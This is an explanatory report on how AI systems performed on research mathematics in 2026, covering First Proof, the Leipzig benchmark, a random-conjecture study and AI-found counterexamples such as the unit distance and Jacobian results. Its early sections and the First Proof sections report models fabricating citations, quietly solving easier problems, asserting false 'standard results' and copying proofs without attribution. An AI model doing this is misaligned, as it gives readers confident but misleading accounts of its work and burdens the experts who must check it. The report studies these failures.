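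The team didn't grade the submissions. According to the Harvard Department of Mathematics, some solutions were nearly impossible to check, and it could be hard to tell how much of the work an AI system had done by itself. OpenAI acknowledged that for some problems people had picked the best of a few attempts, and that its process fell short of a properly controlled evaluation. Google's system Aletheia produced no released solution for four of the ten questions, according to *RMA* (2026), a paper on another AI system for research mathematics. The first batch therefore gave no reliable scores, but it did produce a useful record of how the models went wrong.

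### How the proofs failed

After the deadline, the mathematicians who had set the questions wrote comments on the models' attempts. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) sorted the failures into four types.

One type of error is citation fabrication. On a question in algebraic topology, several attempts cited lemmas that do not exist, and at least one seems to have relied on an invented paper. Another is silent reformulation, in which the model solves an easier problem than the one it was given. Lauren Williams asked for a random process that settles into a particular distribution, without using that distribution to define the steps. The model offered a standard recipe that uses the distribution to define them. A third is a compatibility gap, in which each local step is right but the steps may not fit together. Abouzaid asked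 whether one can always smooth a certain kind of surface made of flat pieces. The model smoothed it near each corner but never checked that the smoothed patches agreed where they overlapped.

The remaining type, which Banerjee and Bhattacharjee call premise smuggling, is the hardest to notice. Hairer asked whether a random field from quantum physics and a shifted copy of it always give probability zero to the same events. The answer is no. The model wrote that the field was equivalent in this sense to a simpler and better-understood one, and called this "a fundamental result in constructive field theory" without citing a source. It then concluded that the answer to Hairer's question was yes. That conclusion does follow from the claim, but the claim is false in three dimensions, the case Hairer had asked about.

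Banerjee and Bhattacharjee report that fabricated citations were the most common failure among the leading models that First Proof had tested. When they generated eight proofs with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model, they could not confirm any fabricated citations, but all eight proofs contained a smuggled premise. Eight proofs of three questions, checked by only one person, are too few to show whether the difference came from the model or the questions. They do show that looking up every reference is not enough to catch every faulty proof. A program that searched for phrases such as "well-known" and asked another model to judge them caught the problem in only four of the eight. In the other four, Gemini had applied a real theorem or a familiar calculation where it does not hold, without using any such phrase.

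A confident wrong proof is also worse for the reader than no answer. If a model reports failure, the mathematician can move on. If it produces a supposedly complete proof, somebody has to read it until they find the error. In the Hairer example, all the reasoning after the false sentence was valid, so a reader who knew less about the subject than Hairer might have checked it carefully and still accepted the result.

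### How the second batch worked

For the second batch, the organisers set up a non-profit foundation and ran the tests themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure in detail. The organisers collected problems from mathematicians in many fields, each with an unpublished proof of at most eight pages, and an expert checked each proof. The contributors promised not to discuss their problems with any AI system, except through a service that kept no data, and not to work for AI companies between March and September. They also wrote down in advance what was new about their proof and how hard they thought the problem was.

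The organisers then tried the candidate problems on several public models, with a 30-minute limit. They dropped two candidates that followed quickly from published results. The models solved none of the ten problems in the final set. This screening probably made the batch harder for AI than a random selection of research lemmas, although the page limit excluded problems with the longest human proofs.

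Testing took place between 28 May and 1 June on cloud computers that the organisers controlled. Each system had one attempt and 24 hours to solve all ten problems, with no human contact. Entrants could use only publicly available models, which excluded Aletheia. OpenAI entered ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt. Three university teams entered harnesses, which are programs that call a model many times to split up a problem, try different approaches and check the results.

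Thirty experts met at Harvard on 4 and 5 June to referee the solutions. They knew each system only by an animal name, such as Ocelot or Badger. Two or three referees read each solution and rated it essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or fit only for rejection. The organisers combined the reports on each solution into one verdict and counted the first two ratings as a pass. Referees counted a mathematical gap in a proof as minor if any mathematician with the right background could obviously repair it, so that nobody would need to check the repair. A correct and comprehensible proof could not fall below minor revisions, however bad its writing or citations.

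### Seven problems out of ten

Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that this total combines the successes of four systems, none of which scored 70% by itself.

| System | Entered by | Main model | Problems passed | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | Team led from ETH Zurich | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186 |
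| UCLA Moonshot Harness | UCLA | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 |
| Momus | Princeton | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | $1,014 |

Technical faults affected two of these scores. ProofCouncil produced nothing on Problem 6 because OpenAI's servers kept returning errors, and the organisers thought it would plausibly have passed otherwise. The Princeton team reported that timing faults had corrupted parts of its run, so its score is weak evidence about Gemini.

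The first three systems relied mainly on the same model, so comparing their results shows what the harnesses added. ProofCouncil passed two problems that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro failed. The UCLA harness passed the same five problems as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro but cost 41 times as much.

Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* called the models useful but deeply flawed assistants. Nature reported that the models had not lived up to the problem-solving skills of top mathematicians. The test did not compare the models with mathematicians, because no mathematicians took it. Each problem was included because its contributor had already solved it, in one case after four or five months of work, so all ten had human solutions from the start.

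### Problem 2, from question to verdict

Richard Schwartz of Brown University contributed a problem about Möbius bands, which are made by giving a strip of paper a half twist and joining its ends. If the strip is too short for its width, it can't form a band without stretching or passing through itself. In 1977 Benjamin Halpern and Charles Weaver conjectured that a strip one unit wide must be more than √3 (about 1.73) units long. Schwartz worked on the conjecture on and off for about four years and published a proof in 2025.

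For First Proof, he replaced the paper with a band of flat triangles that change shape. Each triangle's side along the edge of the band gets shorter, and its other two sides get longer. The problem was to prove that √3 is still the limit, which meant showing that no shorter band works and that some bands only slightly longer do.

Schwartz's theorem about paper does not apply to these bands, but his method of proof can be adapted. He wrote beforehand that a good graduate student who knew his article could probably solve the problem fairly quickly, while someone who didn't might need years. He also wrote that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that did not resemble his own.

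Three of the four systems solved the problem, all by adapting Schwartz's proof. ProofCouncil's solution followed his paper line by line in places, down to the labels B, T, D and H, but never cited it. The UCLA solution cited two older papers on the subject but not Schwartz's. One referee, whose identity the organisers said readers could guess, found it "pretty shocking that mine is not" among the citations. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited Schwartz's paper, but only as background to the second half of its argument, although the first half was the part that followed his proof closely. Princeton's system simply applied the theorem about paper bands to the new bands, and the organisers rejected its solution.

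The three correct solutions received minor revisions. The organisers said that a journal would probably have rejected ProofCouncil's immediately if a human had submitted it, because of the missing attribution. A pass in this batch therefore means that the mathematics was correct or easy to correct, not that the paper was fit to publish. Not all of ProofCouncil's mathematics was copied, however. For the second half of the problem, it built a band out of six triangles, which surprised and impressed the referees. The successful attempts cost between $12 and $562.

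### What the other problems added

ProofCouncil's best work was on Problem 5. Three mathematicians had asked whether an equation with constant random disturbances could settle into more than one long-run pattern of behaviour, and had needed four to five weeks to prove that it couldn't. ProofCouncil found a different proof for $313 and established a stronger intermediate result. All three referees rated the proof essentially flawless.

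ChatGPT 5.5 Pro also claimed a complete proof of Problem 5, but it had misquoted a theorem. The theorem guarantees a property only "almost everywhere", which allows exceptions of probability zero, and the model cited it as if it allowed none. Ruling out those exceptions was the main difficulty of the problem. The organisers noted that a non-expert would find this error hard to isolate. On Problem 4, the same model quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove and attributed it to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem. The paper contains no such theorem. Each of these two solutions cost about $10 to generate and took up three specialists' time.

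Across the batch, referees complained that the solutions covered routine steps in meticulous detail and difficult ones too briefly. Experienced readers expect the opposite, and the imbalance makes a proof slower to check.

Three problems were not solved by any system. According to *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of Nature's report, Johannes Schmitt of the ProofCouncil team found that the team's system had missed the one clever idea in the human proof in some cases, and in others had the right approach but couldn't complete the details. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, said in the same article that the unsolved problems were not necessarily harder, and thought they were further from anything in the published literature. Problem 2 fits this explanation, since the models solved it cheaply with the help of a close precedent, but Problem 5 is a partial exception.

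### The third batch

The organisers ran a third batch in October, with proofs of up to 12 pages. It was the first to penalise wrong answers. Referees scored correctness from −1 to 1 and gave zero for a blank page or an openly partial solution, so withholding a doubtful proof could score higher than submitting it.

Five systems took part. ProofCouncil solved nine problems, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working alone, solved seven. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the other scores: four for MerLean, three for Anthropic's entry Siege, and none for Humanize, which used the open-weight model Kimi K3 (one that anyone can download and run). Only Siege had a clear record of holding back, as it declined to answer five problems and was right on three of the other five. MerLean's result shows that a harness can also make a model perform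 worse. According to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), MerLean relied on GPT-6 Astra and another OpenAI model, yet solved three fewer problems than GPT-6 Astra did alone.

First Proof (2026) reported that each of the ten problems had been solved by at least one system, and that costs had fallen. The GPT-6 Astra run cost $36 and ProofCouncil's $1,888. Attribution was better than in June but still poor. Referees found the citations adequate in four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. The organisers worried that mathematicians without money for computing might be shut out of basic research.

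ChatGPT 5.5 Pro passed five of the ten problems in one First Proof batch, and four months later GPT-6 Astra passed seven of the ten in another. *From Solvers to Research* warns against pooling the two batches, because both the problems and the scoring changed. With so few problems, the difference could also be luck. The improvement is probably real, since other tests from the same months show it too, but First Proof is too small to track progress precisely. Its strength is its referees' reports on individual proofs. The next batch is due in January 2027.

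### Benchmarks in Leipzig

*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test from Germany, for which 49 mathematicians wrote 100 questions between 1 April and 15 May 2026. Most of the work took place at a three-day workshop at the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in the Sciences. As in FrontierMath, each question had to have one definite answer that was hard to guess. The questions drew on published research but covered material that a paper would normally leave out, such as a long worked case. Five models tried each question as it came in, and the organisers accepted it only if at most three answered correctly.

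The questions then went through four stages of testing. The last column of the table shows how many questions no model had solved by the end of each stage.

| Stage | Date in 2026 | Models | Attempts per model | Solved by the best model | Still unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 May | 10 | 1 | 44 | 41 |
| 2 | 22 May | 3 | 20 | 75 | 16 |
| 3 | 2 June | 2 | 3 | 88 | 2 |
| 4 | 28 September | 9 (including two in Pro mode) | 1 | 91 | 1 |

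Stump and colleagues caution that the stages are not directly comparable, because the models also had different tools. In the September stage, the models could search the web and run code. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 90 questions when it could run code and 68 when it couldn't.

Repeated attempts also made a difference. In September, the newest models failed to solve four questions, but weaker models had solved two of those four in May, when they had 20 attempts at each question. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a question on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has about an 88% chance of solving it at least once in 20 attempts (1 − 0.9²⁰).

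Claude Opus 4.7 solved 44 of the questions at least once in 20 attempts, but only 15% of all its attempts were correct. The organisers could identify the correct ones because they had an answer key. Repeated attempts help less in research, where a mathematician with 20 different answers to an open problem has to check them to find the right one, if there is one.

Some of the questions contained errors. An AI review flagged possible mathematical issues in 16 submissions, and the project revised 12 questions and removed three. In later stages the authors corrected four more answers, three of them to what GPT-5.5 Pro had given. A similar review of FrontierMath had found errors in 42% of its problems, so some answers marked wrong in early benchmark scores were probably correct.

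Stump and colleagues concluded that such exercise-style questions had reached their limit for testing the best models. With 100 questions, Leipzig compares models more precisely than First Proof can. But it checks only final answers, as FrontierMath does, and it doesn't test attribution.

### Two hundred conjectures chosen at random

First Proof and Leipzig both used questions that people had already answered. Company announcements are about open problems, but the companies choose which ones to announce. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) tried to find out how models perform on open problems that nobody has selected for success. They collected conjectures from mathematics papers posted to arXiv since February 2026, used models to filter out those that did not seem to be open, and picked 200 papers at random, with one conjecture from each.

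GPT-5.6 Sol tried all 200 conjectures. Those it could not settle went to GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, and those still unsettled went to GPT-6 Astra Pro. Each later model had access to the previous model's failed attempt. Together the models proposed counterexamples to 70 conjectures and proofs of 55, leaving 75 unresolved. The median cost of an attempt was between $0.41 and $1.71, depending on the model.

No expert checked the 125 proposals, so they remain unconfirmed. A fresh copy of the model that had written each solution reviewed it, and 84% passed. The second copy may well repeat the first one's errors. If the model wrongly treats a claim as a "standard result", its reviewer is likely to accept it too. All 17 proposals from GPT-6 Astra Pro passed, compared with between 80% and 85% of the earlier ones. This might mean that its proofs were better, or that it was worse at finding its own mistakes.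 In First Proof, human referees passed only half of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solutions in June, which gives some reason for caution.

Even a correct counterexample may leave the intended question open. Some of the proposed counterexamples were almost as simple as possible, such as a single point with no connections or a group with only one element. The people who posed these conjectures had probably meant to exclude such cases and forgotten to say so. The models' answers often seemed to take this into account, stating that the counterexample refuted the conjecture "exactly as stated" and suggesting how to amend it. Pointing out a missing condition is useful to an author, but it is a small correction. Of the first two models' counterexamples that passed review, about 60% were "off-the-shelf" objects, the kind that a specialist would try first. Each counterexample was again classified by a copy of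 the model that had found it. GPT-6 Astra Pro's counterexamples usually required more work.

The sample is also biased, because a conjecture in a paper from the spring of 2026 may have had no serious attention from anyone but its authors. A success rate on such conjectures is therefore weak evidence of how models would do on famous problems that have resisted experts for decades. Within those limits, this study comes closest to showing what a mathematician might get by giving a model an ordinary open question from a recent paper. Someone would have to referee the answers to find out how many are right. First Proof brought together 30 experts for two days to assess 39 solutions, and Jenne and colleagues had more than three times as many solutions.

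## January to August 2026: open problems solved, and what they showed about the models' strengths

Models solved several other open problems between January and August 2026. Experts read the solutions closely, and their reports changed many mathematicians' minds about what the models could do.

### Erdős problem 728

The factorial n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. If two whole numbers a and b add up to n, then a! × b! always divides n! exactly. Sometimes it still does when a + b is slightly larger than n. For example, 6 and 5 add up to 11, but 6! × 5! is 86,400, which goes into 10! exactly 42 times. Problem 728 is to find how far a + b can exceed n if a! × b! only has to divide n! × (a + b − n)!. Both a and b must be well below n, because otherwise there are easy answers.

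In January an AI system proved that the excess can be about as large as any fixed multiple of log n, for infinitely many n. The proof counts carries in the addition of m to itself, which determine the prime factors of (2m)! / (m! × m!). For m = 5, this number is 252, or 2² × 3² × 7. Ernst Kummer proved in the 19th century that a prime p divides the number once for every carry when you add m to itself in base p. In base 2, 5 is 101, and adding 101 to 101 takes two carries, which matches the 2² in 252. A typical m has plenty of digits large enough to cause a carry. The method can fail only if m has unusually few of these digits in some base, or if one of the numbers just above m is a multiple of an unusually high power of a small prime. Very few values of m have either problem, so a suitable m exists.

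In *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, Sothanaphan (2026) translated an AI-generated proof from Lean into ordinary mathematics and recorded how it was found. Kevin Barreto gave the problem to GPT-5.2 Pro, passed its argument to Aristotle, Harmonic's system for writing Lean proofs, and announced a proof on 4 January. The wording on Bloom's website was vague, and people on its forum decided Barreto had settled only part of what Erdős meant. The next day he asked GPT-5.2 Pro to extend the argument, and by 6 January Aristotle had a formal proof of the full result. Some people thought a human observation had helped, but Barreto explained that it hadn't, and Tao vouched for him. KoishiChan, a forum user who had often found earlier solutions to problems that AI had supposedly solved, searched the literature and found no earlier solution to this one. Problem 728 became the first Erdős problem that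 mathematicians regarded as fully solved by AI on its own.

The AI proof was not a large step, because Carl Pomerance had published closely related work in 2015. When forum participants wrote to him about the proof, he replied that his method could be modified to give a similar result. He needed one extra lemma, identical to one in the AI proof, and his result was slightly stronger.

Most attempts at other Erdős problems failed. The Decoder reported that a database of attempts showed success rates of 1% to 2%, with most of the successes on easier problems. According to *LeanMarathon* (2026), Google DeepMind had 200 candidate solutions graded, and only 6.5% were "meaningfully correct".

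A success could still show where people had gone wrong. An amateur named Price used ChatGPT to solve a 60-year-old question about sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another. In Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, Tao said that people had looked at this problem but had "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one", so it may have been easier than anyone thought.

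### Gowers's experiment in May

Mathematicians at first laughed off the Erdős solutions, but "little by little the laughter has become quieter", Gowers (2026) wrote in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro*. He decided to try a different kind of problem. Papers that introduce a new quantity often contain more questions than their authors have time to think about, and supervisors give these to research students as first problems. Gowers took some from a paper by the number theorist Mel Nathanson.

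They concern how many different totals you can get by adding any two members of a set, or a member to itself. The set {0, 1, 2} gives five totals (0, 1, 2, 3 and 4), and {0, 1, 3} gives six (0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6). A set of k whole numbers always gives between 2k − 1 and k(k + 1)/2 totals. Nathanson had shown that every count in this range is possible using numbers no larger than 2ᵏ − 1, which is over a million for k = 20, and asked whether smaller numbers would do.

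After 17 minutes, ChatGPT produced a construction in which the largest number grows only in proportion to k², the best possible rate. Nathanson's argument had in effect used powers of 2 because all their pairwise sums are different. ChatGPT replaced them with a well-known kind of set that has the same property and much smaller members.

Gowers then asked about sums of three or more members, though he was much less optimistic about this case. Isaac Rajagopal, a student at MIT, had a method for it, but its numbers grew exponentially with k. ChatGPT improved the bound in about 17 minutes. Rajagopal thought the new argument looked correct, so Gowers asked for a further improvement, in which the numbers would grow only like a fixed power of k. Its answer was that this seemed possible, but that some technical statements needed checking. Gowers told it to check them and then write up the result.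 The whole exchange took the model just under two hours, including about 80 minutes to write two preprints. Gowers said that his own mathematical input was zero and that he hadn't even done anything clever with the prompts.

Rajagopal, whose proof the model had built on, considered the first improvement routine and the second "original and clever". His method had used lists such as 1, 4, 16, 64, in which each number is four times the one before. He needed those fourfold relations but few other coincidences among the sums. ChatGPT started with a set that has almost no coincidences, then added four times each member to the set. This gives about half as many useful relations but uses far smaller numbers. Rajagopal wrote that he would have been very proud to find the idea after a week or two, and that as far as he could tell it was completely new. The rest of the proof closely followed his own.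 He judged the result almost certainly correct, though his reading was not a full refereeing.

Gowers put the work at the level of "a perfectly reasonable chapter in a combinatorics PhD". He thought it fell short of amazing because it depended so heavily on Rajagopal's ideas. But he argued that if models can solve gentle open problems, supervisors can no longer give them to beginners in the same way, and a new researcher has to prove something that a model can't. He qualified this by noting that students can use models too, and that although combinatorics usually starts from a question, people in other areas start from a circle of ideas and see where it leads. That requires a sense of what is interesting, and he didn't know how well models would do it.

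### The unit distance problem

Suppose we want to place nine dots on a page so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one inch apart. Placing them in a line, an inch between neighbours, gives eight such pairs, while a three-by-three grid with the same spacing gives 12. A larger square grid of n dots gives slightly fewer than 2n pairs.

In 1946 Erdős found that a finer grid gives more pairs of dots exactly an inch apart. If the spacing is a fifth of an inch, a dot away from the edge has 12 others an inch from it. Four are five steps away along a row or column, and eight are three steps one way and four the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². A large grid of n dots with this spacing has nearly 6n pairs. By choosing spacings that allow more and more of these combinations, Erdős got about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, where c is a constant. The term c/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the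 number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n. He conjectured that nobody could do fundamentally better, and most experts agreed. The best proven upper limit is much higher, about n^(4/3).

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture. The model had found arbitrarily large sets of n dots in which at least n^(1 + ε) pairs are exactly one unit apart, where ε is a positive number that stays fixed as n grows. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter version of the proof, with individual comments from nine mathematicians.

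The model's construction starts with the same grid as Erdős's. Mathematicians often write the grid point with coordinates a and b as the complex number a + bi, where i² = −1. These points can then be multiplied as well as added, and they factor into primes much as whole numbers do. Erdős used more and more primes in this one number system, while the model kept the primes fixed and used an infinite sequence of larger number systems, called number fields, in which the points form grids of higher and higher dimension.

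In each number field, the model's proof uses a large collection of numbers that have length 1 in each of f complex coordinates. Adding one of these numbers to a grid point therefore moves it by exactly 1 in each coordinate. The proof then takes all the grid points in a bounded region. For any point not too close to the edge, adding each number in the collection gives a partner that is also in the region. Keeping only one complex coordinate of each point places the points in the plane and preserves the unit distances. Both the number of points and the number of partners per point grow exponentially with f, so the number of partners per point is roughly a fixed power of the number of points, and this gives the ε. The proof needs infinitely many suitable number fields, which Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich's work from the 1960s provides.

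In the simplified proof, ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, so the guaranteed advantage over Erdős's grid appears only when n is extremely large. But any fixed ε above zero is enough to refute the conjecture. Will Sawin, one of the nine, soon gave an improved construction in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026).

Noga Alon, a leading combinatorialist, called the result an outstanding achievement and thought that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had worked on the problem at some point. Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* "without any hesitation", and that no earlier AI proof had come close to that standard. He had at first misheard the news as a proof of the conjecture, and spent an evening wondering whether it might soon be all over for mathematicians. He was relieved to learn the next morning that it was a disproof.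 He thought a proof would probably have required a major new idea, but could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky.

Bloom was surprised too, though less so once he saw how naturally the construction extended Erdős's. He thought people had missed it because it required an unlikely combination: a good mathematician had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove what Erdős believed, expect other number fields to help, and know enough about infinite towers of them. Sawin explained that even that person might have given up, because replacing Erdős's number system with any other single one gives the same growth rate as before, so nothing suggests that changing fields is worthwhile. The improvement appears only when the fields grow without limit. Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto had briefly looked for a counterexample using number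 fields. He had thought of using fields of increasing size, but he knew that such constructions are hard to control and often fail.

Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard believed that the experts who read the proof could have found a counterexample themselves if they had spent the same time looking for one a month earlier. But without the model's proof, nobody would have had a reason to bring them together. She also pointed out that one success doesn't show how often models produce wrong proofs, and criticised the lack of references to closely related work.

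The commentators disagreed about originality. Arul Shankar, a number theorist, concluded that models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them out. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model had not invented anything fundamentally new and had "just executed like an amazing mathematician". Shankar based part of his case on the model's record of its reasoning, which showed that it spent most of its effort trying to refute the conjecture. But Scientific American notes that outside experts saw only an edited version, so the record is uncertain evidence of how the model searched.

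### The Jacobian conjecture

After the World Cup final on 19 July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, wrote on X, "hello there the jacobian conjecture is false". Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026) reports that he had found a counterexample with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, which had worked on the problem during the match. Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago had suggested the problem to him.

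The Jacobian conjecture is about when a calculation can be undone. For example, the map that sends the point (x, y) to (x, y + x²) can be undone by subtracting x² from the second coordinate. Its Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the map magnifies a small area around each point, is 1 everywhere. A polynomial map can be undone near any point where this determinant is not zero. In 1939, Ott-Heinrich Keller asked whether a polynomial map must be reversible everywhere, by another polynomial map, if its determinant is the same non-zero number at every point. The question applies to any number of dimensions. Stephen Smale included it in his 1998 list of 18 major problems for the next century.

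Alpöge's map works in three dimensions and sends (x, y, z) to the point with these coordinates:

f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Start with the point (0, 0, −1/4). Every term that contains x or y disappears, leaving (−1/4, 0, 0). Now try (1, −3/2, 13/2). Here xy is −3/2, so both 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy equal −1/2. This gives

f₁ = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

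f₂ = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

f₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

The two points have the same image, so no map can send that image back to both of them. *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) gives a third point with this image, (−1, 3/2, 13/2).

*Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) checks the determinant by breaking the map into simpler steps. The determinant of the whole map is the product of the steps' determinants. Let g = 2 − 3xy − x²z, u = 1 + xy, w = gu, P = 4w − 3w² + 2g and Q = w² − w³ + gw. Then f₃ = gx, f₂ = P/(gx) and f₁ = Q/(gx)².

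| Step | Determinant |
|---|---|
| (x, y, z) to (x, xy, x²z) | x³ |
| then to (x, g, u) | 1 |
| then to (x, g, w) | g |
| then to (gx, P, Q) | 2g² |
| then to (gx, P/(gx), Q/(gx)²) | 1/(gx)³ |

All the x's and g's cancel, and the product is 2. Alpöge lists the three coordinates in the opposite order, which changes the sign, so his determinant is −2. The steps divide by gx, but the determinant is a polynomial, so it must also be −2 where gx is zero.

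The counterexample is easy to check, and by 20 July Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) had verified it with the proof assistant Isabelle, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* explains that it is easy to find polynomial maps that merge points, or ones with a constant determinant, but very hard to find one that has both properties.

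Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London called it probably the biggest conjecture in which AI had played a significant role. Andrew Blumberg of Columbia, a member of the First Proof team, was much less impressed. He thought it mostly showed that there are "a lot of polynomials". He also thought Smale had put the problem on his list because he expected a solution to teach people something. Mathew told Fortune (2026) that the models supply the "how" without the "why", and that "it would be nice to be able to tell a story".

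Mathematicians explained why the counterexample works within four days. Tao posted *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) on his blog on 21 July, and two days later David Speyer published a geometric explanation, which Gao sets out in detail. From a point outside a parabola, you can draw two tangents to the curve. So if you describe points of the plane by a place on the curve and a distance along the tangent there, the outside point has two descriptions. A suitable cubic curve gives three, which correspond to the three points with the same image. Normally two descriptions merge when the point lies on the curve, and the determinant is zero there. Alpöge's map pushes these mergers off to infinity, so the determinant is never zero.

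*An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) uses a different idea. No coordinate of a reversible polynomial map can be a product of two non-constant polynomials, but f₃ is x times 2 − 3xy − x²z. So it would have been enough to look for a polynomial that factors and try to extend it to a map with a constant determinant. Blumberg's complaint therefore applies more to the announcement than to what followed. Gao then constructed new counterexamples in four and five dimensions with help from Claude. The two-dimensional conjecture is still open.

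### Two of OpenAI's results from August

In early August OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, and soon faced complaints that it had not properly credited earlier work. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (2026) called all ten "extraordinarily impressive" and singled out two.

One problem concerns multicolour Ramsey numbers. Suppose every two people in a room are joined by a line in one of k colours. The Ramsey number is the smallest number of people for which some three must be joined by lines of the same colour. It is six for two colours and 17 for three. One way to avoid such a triangle is to give each person a different string of k zeros and ones, and colour the line between two people according to the first place where their strings differ. A triangle in a single colour would need three strings that all differ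 from each other in the same place, which is impossible with only two symbols. So 2ᵏ people are not enough. A better pattern starts with five people at the corners of a pentagon, with its sides coloured red and its diagonals blue. Repeating this pattern avoids a one-colour triangle among about 2.24ᵏ people.

OpenAI's proof shows that the answer eventually exceeds Cᵏ for every fixed number C, whereas many mathematicians had expected it to stay below Cᵏ for some C. Gowers had worked on an equivalent problem long ago and had not necessarily expected to see a solution in his lifetime.

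The other result is about groups, which are collections of reversible operations that you can carry out one after another, such as the rotations of a cube. A group is sofic if shuffles of a finite set can imitate any finite part of the group as closely as you like. For example, the slides along the infinite line of whole numbers form a group. You can imitate all slides of up to 100 places by joining a million numbers in a ring and turning it. Turning the ring by seven places and then by five is the same as turning it by 12, just as on the line. In general, the definition allows the imitation to go wrong for a tiny fraction of the set, but different operations must correspond to shuffles that disagree almost everywhere.

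OpenAI's model constructed the first known non-sofic group. Mathematicians had proved several theorems for sofic groups but not for groups in general. Judging from talks he had attended, Gowers considered whether non-sofic groups exist to be one of the most important unsolved problems in group theory.

### Are models especially good at counterexamples?

In a post published on 12 August, Gowers noted that almost all of the models' most famous results were counterexamples, including the unit distance disproof and Alpöge's map. He examined the obvious theory that models have a special talent for finding counterexamples.

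He found it surprisingly hard to define a counterexample, because it isn't enough for a statement to claim that something exists. In 1937 Ivan Vinogradov proved that there is a number beyond which every odd number is the sum of three primes. Formally, he proved that a number with a certain property exists, but nobody would call this finding an example, because all the difficulty lies in finding the three primes. Ordinary proofs also involve many searches for things that exist, such as a property that links what you know to what you want to prove, so a talent for existence questions would help with nearly all of mathematics.

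A counterexample also has to refute something that people had good reason to believe. Gowers doubted that many experts had strongly believed that every group is sofic, and several had already suggested ways to build one that wasn't. So he preferred to call OpenAI's group the first example of a non-sofic group. He had weakly expected the Ramsey result, so he considered it an example too, though it was a counterexample for people who had expected exponential growth.

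Gowers's own explanation starts from two undisputed strengths. The models know a great deal of mathematics, and they work fast enough to make many failed attempts. These strengths suit some ways of looking for an example, such as going through standard ones, choosing one at random, or building one step by step to meet a list of easy requirements. Other ways depend more on judgement, such as leaving the object undefined and using the proof to work out what properties it needs, or trying to prove the opposite and learning from where the attempt fails. These require knowing whether you are making progress, and Gowers thought the models did not yet have a good enough "nose" for this.

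When he worked with ChatGPT 5.6 Pro, its approaches often sounded promising until he thought about them carefully. Some responses ended with a statement that the model had not answered his question but had reduced it to a narrower one. He found this encouraging until it had happened five times without obvious progress. Pixton found a similar mix of strengths in 2026. He considered models poor at explaining other people's mathematics but good at checking his own ideas, for example by finding an easy counterexample or a standard proof.

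Gowers gave two reasons why judgement might not improve automatically as models get larger. Published proofs leave out the dead ends, so models have little material from which to learn which directions to abandon. And a system that can explore thousands of dead ends has less need to avoid them. He suggested that developers could penalise wasted exploration during training.

He also thought that experts' reactions supported his account, because they were often amazed by a solution at first and then realised that a suitable expert could have found it with a small hint. In his comments on the unit distance proof, he had proposed measuring a proof's difficulty by the length of the shortest list of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. For the unit distance proof, the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalise Erdős's number system, and to try a sequence of ever larger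 fields while keeping the primes small. He guessed that the list would be much longer for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's celebrated work on a related problem of Erdős, which brought unexpected tools into the subject.

Tsimerman comments that a finished proof always makes it tempting to "declare it obvious after the fact", which is a good objection to this kind of reasoning. Wood's belief that the experts would have found the counterexample has the same weakness, because nobody can now test it. Shankar's reading of the model's reasoning also fits poorly with blind trial and error. He saw it drop many ideas quickly, then work quite methodically towards the proof once it reached the crucial one. That looks rather like an instinct for promising ideas, although the caution about the edited record applies here too.

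A test with a fixed budget gives Gowers's account some support. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five AI systems 68 unsolved Erdős problems that Bloom had chosen for interest and difficulty, with $300 to spend on each. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them. The systems had to write their proofs in Lean, which is harder than writing an ordinary proof, but the result suggests that inexpensive trial and error solves few problems of this quality.

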